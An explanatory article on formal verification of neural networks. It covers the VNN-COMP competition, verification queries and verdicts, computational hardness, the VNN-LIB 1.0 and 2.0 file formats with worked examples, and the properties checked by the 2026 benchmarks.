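# Neural network verification queries: what VNN-COMP checks, and what changes for systems that evolve in continuous time

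## What does it mean to verify a neural network?

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that uses mathematical proof to check software and hardware. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a requirement, then tries either to prove that the network meets the requirement on every input in a stated range or to find an input on which the network violates it.

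The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) grew out of a 2019 workshop and has run every year since 2020. Its founders wanted a way to compare existing verifiers, and hoped to bring together researchers working on the problem and help shape the field (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

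### The network as a function

Once training has fixed its weights, a network is a function f that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. The calculation passes through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the result. The activation function that matters most here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

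ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A positive number passes through unchanged and a negative number becomes 0. A node is active in the first case and inactive in the second.

A network with two such nodes is small enough to work out by hand, and it will serve as the running example. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2

To find how large y can get, we can consider four cases, because each of the two nodes is either active or inactive. In each case, y is a linear expression.

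| Active nodes | y equals | Upper limit on y |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 2·x1 | 2 |
| h1 only | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| h2 only | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

So the maximum of y is 2, reached for instance at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where both nodes equal 1. The claim "y stays below 1.5" is false, and the point (1, 0) is a counterexample. The claims "y stays below 2.5" and "y stays below 3.5" are both true, but the second should be easier to prove because 3.5 is much further above the maximum.

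### The question put to the verifier

All three claims have the same form. There is an input region X, here the square of permitted values for x1 and x2, and there is a set U of unsafe outputs, here all values of y at or above the claimed limit. The general query is:

Is there an x in X such that f(x) lies in U?

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) defines the problem this way, using linear inequalities to describe both the inputs and the outputs. A competition query also has a time limit and comes in standard file formats.

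A more serious example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 prototype networks for it. Each network takes five measurements (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), scores five manoeuvres, and advises the one with the lowest score. One requirement was that if an intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. For this requirement, X is a range for each of the five measurements. U always describes violations of the requirement, so here it contains every set of scores in which "strong right" is not the lowest.

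Engineers had tested the collision avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because the inputs vary continuously and a faulty region can lie between the tested points. In the two-neuron network, for example, the claim "y stays below 1.99" is false, but the inputs that violate it fill only about a quarter of one per cent of the square. A hundred points drawn at random will miss all of them about 78 per cent of the time. With hundreds of inputs instead of two, a faulty region can be a far smaller fraction of the input space.

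Most verifiers begin with a guided search for counterexamples, which works better than random sampling. A common method is projected gradient descent, which adjusts an input step by step to bring the output closer to U. This search can also miss counterexamples. The 2026 competition included SoundnessBench, a benchmark of 60 synthetic queries whose designers planted counterexamples that this kind of search tends to miss. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that relied on gradient search, found none of them. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45, so treating SuperSimple's failed searches as evidence of safety would have been wrong at least 45 times.

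### Sat, unsat and no answer

A requirement is a statement about all inputs in X. It holds exactly when no bad input exists, so we can check it by answering the query of whether there is one. The query suits a computer better because it gives the program something definite to look for, and finding a single bad input proves that the requirement fails.

The names of the verdicts come from logic. *Sat*, short for satisfiable, means that some input satisfies the conditions describing a violation, so a counterexample exists and the property is false. *Unsat* means that no input does, so the property holds. The verdicts are easy to confuse because sat sounds like a good result. In the running example, the correct verdict is sat for "y stays below 1.5", with (1, 0) as the counterexample, and unsat for "y stays below 2.5".

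A tool may also return *unknown*, when it gives up without establishing either verdict, or reach its time limit, which is recorded as a *timeout*. Neither outcome is evidence that the network satisfies or violates the property.

Anyone can check a sat verdict by running the network on the counterexample and looking at the output. An unsat verdict usually comes without a proof, so the user has to trust the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues name proofs of unsat that others can check as a longer-term goal for the competition.

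A counterexample shows that the network violates the property as written, but sometimes the property needs changing. In the ACAS Xu study, one property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier found violations in 35 networks. These were acceptable because the designers knew that the networks were strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. Another counterexample exposed a real mismatch between a network and the lookup table it was meant to replace, and the team planned to retrain the network.

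### Soundness, completeness and over-approximation

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is *complete* if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. A verifier can be one without the other. For example, a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound but incomplete.

Most sound tools rest on *over-approximation*. They compute a set that contains every possible output and possibly other values, because finding the exact set may take a lot of computation. Suppose a tool has established that y in the running example lies between 0 and 3. This is correct, though the true range is 0 to 2. It is enough to prove "y stays below 3.5", but not to settle "y stays below 2.5", which is true, or "y stays below 1.5", which is false, because y may not reach every value between 0 and 3. A tool that stops there has to answer "unknown" to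 both, so it is sound but incomplete. To become complete, it needs a way to tighten the set until the extra values no longer affect the answer.

SuperSimple works this way by design and stops if its bounds do not suffice. In 2026 it solved 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries. PyRAT, a French verifier, keeps refining its bounds. Its developers describe these output bounds as a sound over-approximation and the tool as complete for ReLU networks, "given enough time", in their entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. That condition matters in a timed competition. PyRAT solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries in 2026 but ran out of time on many others.

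The opposite error is to compute too small a set. SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, runs the network on many sample points, improves the most extreme ones by optimisation, and uses the range of outputs it finds as its estimate of the network's possible outputs. That estimate is an *under-approximation*, which means it may omit outputs the network can produce, so SobolBox's developer calls its unsat verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The method is a sophisticated form of testing. Its verdicts may well be right most of the time, but the user cannot tell which ones are wrong.

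### How hard is the problem?

A network with n ReLU nodes has up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive nodes, which is why the table for the two-neuron network had four rows. Within any one pattern the network is linear, and linear programming, a standard method, answers the query quickly. But there can be far too many patterns to check one by one. An ACAS Xu network, with 300 nodes, has up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 10⁹⁰.

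There is probably no shortcut that always avoids the patterns. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that the query is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

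Their argument starts from a problem already known to be NP-complete, 3-SAT. It gives a set of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each made of three variables or their negations, and asks whether some assignment makes every clause true. The proof turns such a formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the negation of x becomes 1 − x. A clause with the three values q1, q2 and q3 becomes

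1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

which equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The network adds up its clauses, and the query asks whether the total can equal the number of clauses. If a fast verifier existed, it would solve 3-SAT.

There is a catch, because inputs to a network can take values between 0 and 1. Set every input to 0.5 and every clause comes out as 1, whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues added a guard for each input that should have forced it close to 0 or 1:

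ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

with ε a small constant, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. But at x = 0.5 the guard returns 0, which is within the permitted range. Requiring it to equal ε exactly would do the job, since only x = 0 and x = 1 reach that value. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in both halves of the original proof, repaired them, and confirmed the theorem. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. If the number of ReLU nodes has a fixed limit, on the other hand, a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the query.

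The theorem implies that no sound and complete verifier can finish in polynomial time on every query, unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time. This limit concerns the worst case, and results on particular networks have been fairly encouraging. On one ACAS Xu property, Katz and colleagues' verifier needed about 1.5 million case splits across 41 networks, a tiny fraction of the possible patterns. It took about 2.7 hours per network on average and timed out on four others. In 2026, helped by better algorithms and graphics processors, three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Four tools also solved all 100 queries in a benchmark built, as in the hardness proof, from 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables.

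Tools still cannot solve some other queries. In 2026, the best tool solved 38 of 60 robustness queries for image classifiers. The proposer of these queries chose them to include many slow cases.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that limiting a network to few inputs or few layers does not, in general, make the worst case easy. Brute-force verification goes through all the linear pieces of a network. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and n hidden nodes, this takes time that grows roughly as n to the power (ℓ − 1)·d. They showed that this method is essentially the best possible, under a standard assumption about how hard 3-SAT is.

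Soltanalian (2026) proved in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that some networks remain hard to verify after small random changes to every weight, again under a standard assumption. The difficulty therefore does not always depend on perfectly tuned weights. He notes that the theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard. For now, people mostly find out whether a given network is tractable by trying to verify it.

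### Differential equations

Everything so far concerns a single calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers. A physical system such as an aircraft changes continuously, and the usual way to describe it is a differential equation, a rule that gives the rate of change of the system's state at each moment. The state is the list of numbers that describes the system, such as its position and speed. For example, dx/dt = −x makes x shrink at a rate equal to its current size. A solution is the path that the state follows from a given starting state. Starting from x = 2, the path is x(t) = 2·e⁻ᵗ, which falls to about 0.74 after one unit of time. Few equations of practical interest have a solution this simple, so a computer normally approximates the path in small steps. A set of starting states replaces the input region, and the safety question is whether any path from that set ever enters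 the unsafe set. This question covers infinitely many moments as well as infinitely many starting states.

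## How is a verification query written down?

A VNN-COMP entrant receives each query as two files, along with a time limit. One file contains the trained network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format. The other contains the conditions on the network's inputs and outputs in VNN-LIB format. The competition has used both formats since 2021.

### The network file and the conditions file

Engineers use ONNX to move trained models between machine-learning programs. An ONNX file lists the network's operations, the connections between them and the weights. The two-neuron network needs a matrix multiplication to form x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, a ReLU, and a second matrix multiplication to add the results. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB covers 21 ONNX operations, according to Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*.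 They left others out partly because they wanted only operations whose meaning was well understood.

VNN-LIB borrows its notation from SMT-LIB, a standard language for programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. An SMT-LIB file is self-contained, so it would have to spell out every node of the network as an equation. VNN-LIB instead leaves the network in a separate ONNX file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is deliberate, because it lets the verifier work on the file that engineers deploy rather than on a translation of it. If the translation contained an error, a proof about it might not hold for the deployed network. The drawback is that the meaning of a VNN-LIB file depends on what the ONNX file computes, and therefore on how ONNX defines its operations.

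### The two-neuron example, line by line

Here is a version 1.0 file for the claim "y stays below 1.5":

```
; Inputs: the square from -1 to 1
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))

; Output: a violation of the claim
(assert (>= Y_0 1.5))
```

Text after a semicolon is a comment. Numbering starts at 0, so the input x1 becomes `X_0`, x2 becomes `X_1`, and the only output is `Y_0`. The comparison sign comes before the two values it compares, so `(<= X_0 1.0)` means `X_0` is at most 1. The four conditions on `X_0` and `X_1` define the input region, and the condition on `Y_0` defines the unsafe outputs. All five conditions must hold at the same time.

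The weights and the two hidden nodes don't appear in these lines because the verifier reads them from the ONNX file. As before, the correct verdict is sat, with (1, 0) as a counterexample, and changing 1.5 to 2.5 makes it unsat.

Files for larger networks look much the same but are longer. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so a file with a lower and an upper bound for each value has 6,144 conditions on the inputs alone.

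### Why the file describes a violation

Under the competition rules that Ladner and colleagues set out, the assertions in a file describe a counterexample, so a verdict of unsat proves the property. The file's writer must therefore negate the requirement, which is easy to get wrong.

Demarchi and colleagues use a network for adaptive cruise control as their example. It takes the car's speed, the relative speed of the car in front and the distance between the two, and returns an acceleration that should lie between −3 and 1. Their paper treats the conditions on the output as a safe zone. Suppose someone copied that range into a competition file:

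```
(assert (>= Y_0 -3.0))
(assert (<= Y_0 1.0))
```

The verifier would now search for an input that produces an acceptable acceleration. It would almost certainly find one and answer sat, even if the network were perfectly safe. The competition needs the opposite condition:

```
(assert (or (< Y_0 -3.0) (> Y_0 1.0)))
```

The requirement joins its two limits with "and", but the violation joins them with "or", because breaking either limit is enough.

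The same thing happens with image classifiers. Suppose a network scores four classes, numbered 0 to 3, and the requirement is that class 3 always wins. This means that `Y_3` is greater than `Y_0`, greater than `Y_1` and greater than `Y_2`. A violation occurs as soon as one rival scores at least as much as class 3:

```
(assert (or
  (>= Y_0 Y_3)
  (>= Y_1 Y_3)
  (>= Y_2 Y_3)))
```

With three separate assertions instead of one "or", the verifier would search for an input on which all three other classes score at least as high as class 3. Unsat would then prove only that class 3 always beats at least one other class, a much weaker result. In ACAS Xu the lowest score wins, so the inequalities are reversed. The requirement to advise a strong right turn becomes an "or" over the other four manoeuvres.

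### Combining boxes and alternatives

The input region can consist of several boxes. Each box is an "and" of bounds, and an "or" joins the boxes. For example, we can restrict the two-neuron network to the left and right edges of the square:

```
(assert (or
  (and (>= X_0 -1.0) (<= X_0 -0.5)
       (>= X_1 -1.0) (<= X_1 1.0))
  (and (>= X_0 0.5) (<= X_0 1.0)
       (>= X_1 -1.0) (<= X_1 1.0))))
(assert (>= Y_0 1.5))
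```

A verifier can treat this as two smaller queries. In the left box, y is at most 0.5, so that query is unsat. The right box contains (1, 0), so that query is sat. The whole query is unsat only if every smaller query is unsat, so here it is sat.

Competition files use this "or" of "and" conditions for both inputs and outputs. Each input box is paired with each output alternative, so two boxes and three rival classes give six cases. Any nesting of "and" and "or" can be rewritten in this form, but the number of cases can grow quickly. For example, ten separate assertions with two alternatives each produce 1,024 combinations. A Python package from the VNN-LIB project does the rewriting automatically and can also convert a new file into the form used in earlier competitions.

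### Four faults in version 1.0

Roy and colleagues find four serious faults in version 1.0. It can express too little, and it has no formal syntax, no types, and no defined semantics, which means that nothing specifies exactly what mathematical problem a file represents.

Without a formal syntax, different tools accepted slightly different files. Published descriptions of the format also differ. Demarchi and colleagues require variable names to match the names inside the ONNX file, whereas Roy and colleagues describe a convention in which input names start with X and output names start with Y. Demarchi and colleagues also number array entries inconsistently. Their text specifies row-major order (row by row), but their formula numbers the entries column by column. In an array with two rows and three columns, the entry in row 0, column 1 is number 1 according to the text and number 2 according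 to the formula. A tool that followed the formula could attach a bound to the wrong pixel.

The format's expressive power is limited because it assumes one network with one input array and one output array. To check requirements that compare two networks, or two runs of the same network, people merged the networks into a single ONNX file before verification. Roy and colleagues object that a verifier then cannot reuse results about one copy for the other, and that the merged file is no longer the one in use. When the format could not express a condition, some benchmark designers also built it into the network.

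The lack of types matters because computers run networks with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, while many verifiers assume exact arithmetic. A version 1.0 file cannot specify which kind of arithmetic its author wants.

Because the semantics is missing, there is no exact definition of a correct answer, so no one can prove that a verifier answers queries correctly. The same problem affects programs that generate or simplify queries, and it holds back work on checkable proofs of unsat. What version 1.0 could express is also somewhat unclear. Roy and colleagues say that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0, but Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the things version 1.0 could not express.

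### What version 2.0 adds

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on 14 December 2025. A version 2.0 file has a line with the version number, then one or more network declarations, then the assertions. Without the version line, the two-neuron example looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))

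(assert (>= X[0,0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0,0] 1.5))
```

The declaration describes a network called `f` that takes an array with one row and two columns and returns a single number. The element type `float32` means 32-bit floating-point numbers. `X[0,1]` is the entry in row 0, column 1, which is the input x2.

The user links `f` to an ONNX file when starting the verifier, because the declaration does not name one. The verifier matches inputs and outputs by their order, so the names `X` and `Y` need not appear in the file. Engineers can therefore export a model again with different internal names without rewriting the query.

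A network can now have several inputs and outputs of different types. Roy and colleagues give the example of a model that takes an image and ten numbers describing it, and returns an object's position as 16-bit integers and a floating-point score for each of 1,000 classes.

A query can also include conditions on values inside the network. Suppose the ONNX file for the two-neuron network uses the name "hidden" for the pair (h1, h2). We can then ask whether both nodes can reach 1.1 on the same input:

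```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-hidden H float32 [1,2] "hidden")
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))

; the four bounds on X, as before
(assert (>= H[0,0] 1.1))
(assert (>= H[0,1] 1.1))
```

Each node can reach 2 by itself, but when both are active, their sum is 2·x1, which is at most 2. They therefore cannot both reach 1.1, and the verdict is unsat. Conditions like this refer to the ONNX file's internal names, so if a new export renames "hidden", the query needs to change too.

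Both sides of a comparison must have the same type, even where a conversion would be harmless, such as from 16-bit to 32-bit floating-point numbers. The value 0.5 is acceptable as a `float32` but not as an integer.

A query can also use a special type called `real`, which permits the verifier to treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. Whoever writes the query then accepts that rounding may make the verdict wrong for the network as it runs. A query that uses `real` must use it for every variable. Roy and colleagues consider analysis over exact real numbers potentially unsound, but they chose to permit it explicitly rather than declare the many existing verifiers that work this way non-compliant.

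### Two copies of one network

Monotonicity means that raising a certain input never lowers the network's output. One might want this of a network that estimates collision risk from a vehicle's speed, for example. A violation involves two runs of the network, with inputs that differ only in speed, where the higher speed gets the lower risk estimate.

Version 2.0 handles this by declaring the network twice. The following query checks whether y in the two-neuron network can fall when x1 rises and x2 stays the same:

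```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [1,2])
  (declare-output B real [1,1]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [1,2])
  (declare-output D real [1,1]))

; both inputs lie in the square
(assert (and (>= A[0,0] -1.0) (<= A[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= A[0,1] -1.0) (<= A[0,1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= C[0,0] -1.0) (<= C[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= C[0,1] -1.0) (<= C[0,1] 1.0)))

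; C has the same x2 as A and at least as large an x1
(assert (>= C[0,0] A[0,0]))
(assert (== C[0,1] A[0,1]))

; violation: the output for C is lower
(assert (< D[0,0] B[0,0]))
```

The verdict is unsat because neither h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) nor h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) decreases as x1 increases, so their sum doesn't either. The network is not monotonic in x2, so swapping the roles of the two inputs in the query changes the verdict to sat. One counterexample is A = (0, −1) and C = (0, 0), where x2 rises from −1 to 0 while y falls from 1 to 0.

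The line `(equal-to f)` means that `g` is the same model file as `f`. A different file that computes the same function does not qualify. The verifier can use this to transfer bounds from one copy to the other, which Roy and colleagues expect to make verification far more efficient.

A related statement, `isomorphic-to`, is for two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. It also covers quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with less precision to save memory and time. The shapes of the inputs and outputs must match, but their types may differ. The rule against comparing different types still applies, so a query cannot directly compare a floating-point output with an integer one. Declaring both networks with the type `real` avoids this restriction, but the query then ignores rounding.

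### What a query means exactly

The semantics of version 2.0 turns each query into one mathematical question. To evaluate it, we choose a value for every declared input and run each network, which determines all the hidden values and outputs. Then we check the assertions. The query is satisfiable if at least one choice of inputs makes all of them true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. If X stands for all the inputs together, M(X) for everything the networks calculate from them, and a₁ to aₘ for the assertions, the question is whether

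∃X: a₁(X, M(X)) ∧ a₂(X, M(X)) ∧ … ∧ aₘ(X, M(X))

is true. The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∧ means "and". Only the inputs are free to vary, so a verifier that answers sat has to supply values for the inputs and nothing else.

Contradictory conditions make any property look proved. If the bounds on `X_0` in the first file were swapped, requiring it to be at least 1 and at most −1, no input would satisfy the assertions and the verdict would be unsat whatever the network does. A type check cannot catch this mistake, because each line is valid.

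The formula also assumes that M is a known function, although ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues deal with this through what they call a *network theory*, a list of everything a model format must supply before a VNN-LIB query has a meaning. It includes the number types, the rules for adding, multiplying and comparing those numbers, a way to refer to values inside a network, and the mathematical function each model file represents.

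The VNN-LIB standard refers only to this list, and each version of ONNX supplies its own entries. A new floating-point type in a future version of ONNX would therefore change the entries but not the standard. The verifier reads the version of ONNX's operations from the model file, and it should report an error if a query involves several files with different versions.

This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves ONNX without an exact definition. A working group formed in 2024 to define the meaning of a subset of ONNX, and as of 2026 it had not announced a release date. Version 2.0 therefore gives queries an exact meaning only if someone defines what the network computes. The designers also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs. This gives good assurance that the rules of the language are consistent, but it does not define ONNX.

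### What the language leaves out

Every query has a single "there exists" in front of it, and its assertions cannot contain "for every" or "there exists". This rules out some natural requirements, such as that for every position of a car, some steering command avoids a collision. A violation is a position in which every command fails, and the language cannot express "every command" when the commands form a continuous range.

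A query can only use the variables of the networks it declares. In a query about an image rotated by an unknown angle, for instance, the angle cannot be a separate variable. Whoever writes the query has to either extend the network with layers that calculate the pixels from the angle or replace the set of rotated images with a box that contains them.

The arithmetic consists of addition, subtraction and multiplication. This allows polynomials, such as the square of an input, but not trigonometric functions, which are common in the equations of motion of aircraft and robots.

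A query also cannot refer directly to derivatives, which measure how fast an output changes as an input changes. Using two copies of a network can sometimes achieve something similar, as in the monotonicity example. Roy and colleagues report that they have already received one proposal to support derivatives and another to standardize the format for proofs of unsat.

The language has no built-in way to represent time. Demarchi and colleagues noted this about version 1.0 in 2023 and suggested that recurrent networks, which process sequences, might need an extension. Version 2.0 can represent a fixed number of time steps by linking copies of a network so that the output of one feeds the next. But a file cannot contain a differential equation or a condition that must hold at every moment between two steps.

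### How widely tools use version 2.0

The designers have tried to make the change easy. Daggitt's announcement came with free software, available in several programming languages, for reading the new files. He says it reads files 2 to 1,000 times faster than some existing verifiers do. He also planned for a team of students to help developers upgrade their tools.

The standard includes a common set of commands for running verifiers, including one that reports the features a tool supports. A tool can therefore adopt version 2.0 without handling multiple networks or hidden values. The VNN-LIB project collects these reports in a database, where users can search for verifiers that handle, say, polynomial conditions and convolutional networks.

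In VNN-COMP 2026, all 24 regular-track benchmarks came in both version 1.0 and version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of the version 2.0 files and fell back on version 1.0 when they couldn't. Because a version 1.0 file was available for every query in this track, the results show little about the features new in version 2.0.

The four benchmarks that came only in version 2.0 are a better test. They contain 50 queries each, or 200 of the competition's 3,618. Six of the 13 entrants solved at least one of these queries. They were α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Vibecheck (built by researchers at Stony Brook University with an AI coding assistant), CORA (from the Technical University of Munich), and NNV and n2v (both from Vanderbilt University). The table gives the number of queries each tool solved, with a dash where Ladner and colleagues list no result.

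| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | n2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control, non-linear | 50 | 49 | 49 | – | 19 | 39 |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 50 | 38 | 40 | 32 | – | – |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 50 | 50 | 50 | 47 | 50 | – |
| Smart turn, multimodal | 50 | 50 | – | – | – | – |

These results are encouraging, but the benchmarks may be easier than they look. All 50 monotonicity queries and all 50 smart turn queries were sat, so a tool only had to find a counterexample to answer each one. Roy and colleagues expect `equal-to` to help by letting tools share bounds between copies. This should matter most when a tool has to prove that no counterexample exists, which no query in the monotonicity benchmark requires.

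Among the other entrants, SobolBox accepts only version 1.0, and Agate, an early-stage tool, could not yet read strict inequalities such as the `<` in the monotonicity query. The organisers nevertheless aim to move the competition entirely to version 2.0 in 2027.

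## Which properties do the competition's benchmarks check?

VNN-COMP 2026 had 30 benchmarks, up from the 25 that Kaulen and colleagues list for 2025. They contain 553 networks and 3,618 queries. Tool developers, companies and university groups proposed the benchmarks, so the collection reflects what they found interesting or difficult. Nearly a third of the queries concern small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases). The table groups the benchmarks listed by Ladner and colleagues according to the property each one checks.

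| What the queries check | Benchmarks | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Rules over ranges of physical measurements | ACAS Xu | 186 |
| Robustness of image classifiers | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, ViT, Challenging Certified Training, CORA, VGGNet16, Traffic Signs, MetaRoom | 1,003 |
| Behaviour on images from another model | cGAN, Distribution Shift | 93 |
| Robustness of sentence classifiers | safeNLP | 1,080 |
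| Error limits and monotonicity | NN4Sys, Collins RUL | 256 |
| Object detection | YOLO | 72 |
| Constraints of a power grid | ml4acopf | 69 |
| Parts of control systems | LinearizeNN, LSNC-ReLU, cersyve | 152 |
| Synthetic or rewritten problems that test verifiers | SoundnessBench, SAT ReLU, ReluSplitter, TLLVerifyBench | 312 |
| No published description | seven others | 395 |

The last row includes the four benchmarks that exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0.

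### Rules over physical measurements

The ACAS Xu queries are the easiest to interpret because every input is a physical measurement. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time in seconds until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has about 13,000 parameters. Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which gives 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 queries.

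Property 3 covers an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The network must not advise "clear of conflict" (no manoeuvre is needed). Katz and colleagues give the ranges in feet, radians and feet per second, but the competition's networks take rescaled inputs. *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a worked example from MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, converts each measurement by subtracting a fixed mean and dividing by a fixed range. A distance of 1,500 feet becomes (1,500 − 19,791.091) / 60,261, or about −0.3035.

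| Input | Physical range | Rescaled range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
| Direction of the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| Heading of the intruder relative to the aircraft | 3.10 to π | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
| Speed of the aircraft | 980 to 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Speed of the intruder | 960 to 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The property sets only lower limits on the speeds, so the upper limits here are the largest speeds in the ten properties. The network chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest score, so an input violates the property if "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the other four manoeuvres. The file therefore joins the four comparisons with "and", rather than the "or" used for the strong right turn.

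Other properties have different regions. Property 5, about the strong right turn, covers distances from 250 to 400 feet. Property 7 applies when the vertical separation is large and forbids strong turns at any distance up to 60,760 feet and at any angle. Property 6 needs two boxes because the intruder can be on either side.

A query with clear ranges can still lose its intended meaning. Katz and colleagues left three networks out of property 3: those for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and a τ of 60, 80 or 100 seconds. They do not explain the omission, but the likely reason is that "clear of conflict" is reasonable advice in these cases. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they pass within a second, while they stay separated in altitude for at least a minute.

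The competition nevertheless checks property 3 on all 45 networks, following later work by the same group. MathWorks' companion example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, shows that the property holds on 42 networks and fails on the other three, which the original study left out.

Property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory, has a similar problem. MathWorks found counterexamples on 39 networks. For 34 of these, the previous advisory was a turn, and the designers had already accepted such violations. The original study did not apply the property to the other five. So at least 42 of the 47 counterexamples in the ACAS Xu benchmark are not faults by the original study's standards. The benchmark is still a fair test of verifiers, but its number of sat verdicts is a poor measure of how safe the networks are.

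### Small changes to an image

Nobody can write down the range of pixel values that make up a picture of a cat. Queries about image classifiers therefore start from a particular image and require that small changes leave its label the same. Katz and colleagues define a network as δ-locally-robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to x and to every x′ with

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ

The expression on the left is the largest change in any single input. The region is therefore a box centred on x.

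The ViT benchmark, for example, uses two vision transformers, which are image networks that combine information from all parts of the picture. Its images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and each has 3,072 colour values as inputs. Image files usually store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the query allows each value to rise or fall by up to one step. Even if we count only whole steps, the box contains about 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits. An image in the box violates the property if any other class scores at least as high as the correct one.

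The two transformers have only about 68,000 and 76,000 parameters because the proposers made them shallow and narrow to keep verification feasible. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet use more conventional networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. They have 100 and 200 classes, respectively, so a violation can occur in 99 or 199 ways. VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, and its queries allow changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image.

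The number of parameters alone doesn't predict difficulty well. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries for the larger VGGNet16 but only 123 of the 200 ViT queries.

Each of these verdicts concerns one image, so 200 unsat verdicts prove robustness around only those 200 images. Katz and colleagues also defined a global version of robustness, which compares two copies of a network on any two inputs that are close together, but they could prove it only for small networks.

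### Images produced by another model

Two benchmarks replace the pixel box with images from a generative model. In cGAN, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the distance from the image. The proposers joined the two into one network with five inputs, in versions that have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters.

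The region is a small range for each of the five inputs. The estimated distance must stay within a slightly wider range around the same centre. Of the 21 queries, the best tools proved 8 and found counterexamples for 12. An unsat verdict here means the two networks agree about the distance, but it does not prove that a person would see a vehicle that far away, since both networks could be wrong in the same way.

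The Distribution Shift benchmark checks whether a classifier still reads a handwritten digit correctly when the digit is distorted. A generative model takes the digit and a short code for the type of distortion, here a sideways slant called shear, and produces the slanted digit for the classifier to read. The digit stays fixed, and the classifier must be right for every code in a small region. The combined networks have 342,000 to 855,000 parameters. The proposers argue that researchers mostly study artificial changes to pixels, although real-world changes matter in practice.

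### Sentences as points in space

The safeNLP benchmark concerns filters for chatbots. One of its two datasets contains questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other contains medical queries. The language model Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. A small network with 30 inputs, 128 hidden nodes and two outputs classifies the embedding as positive or negative.

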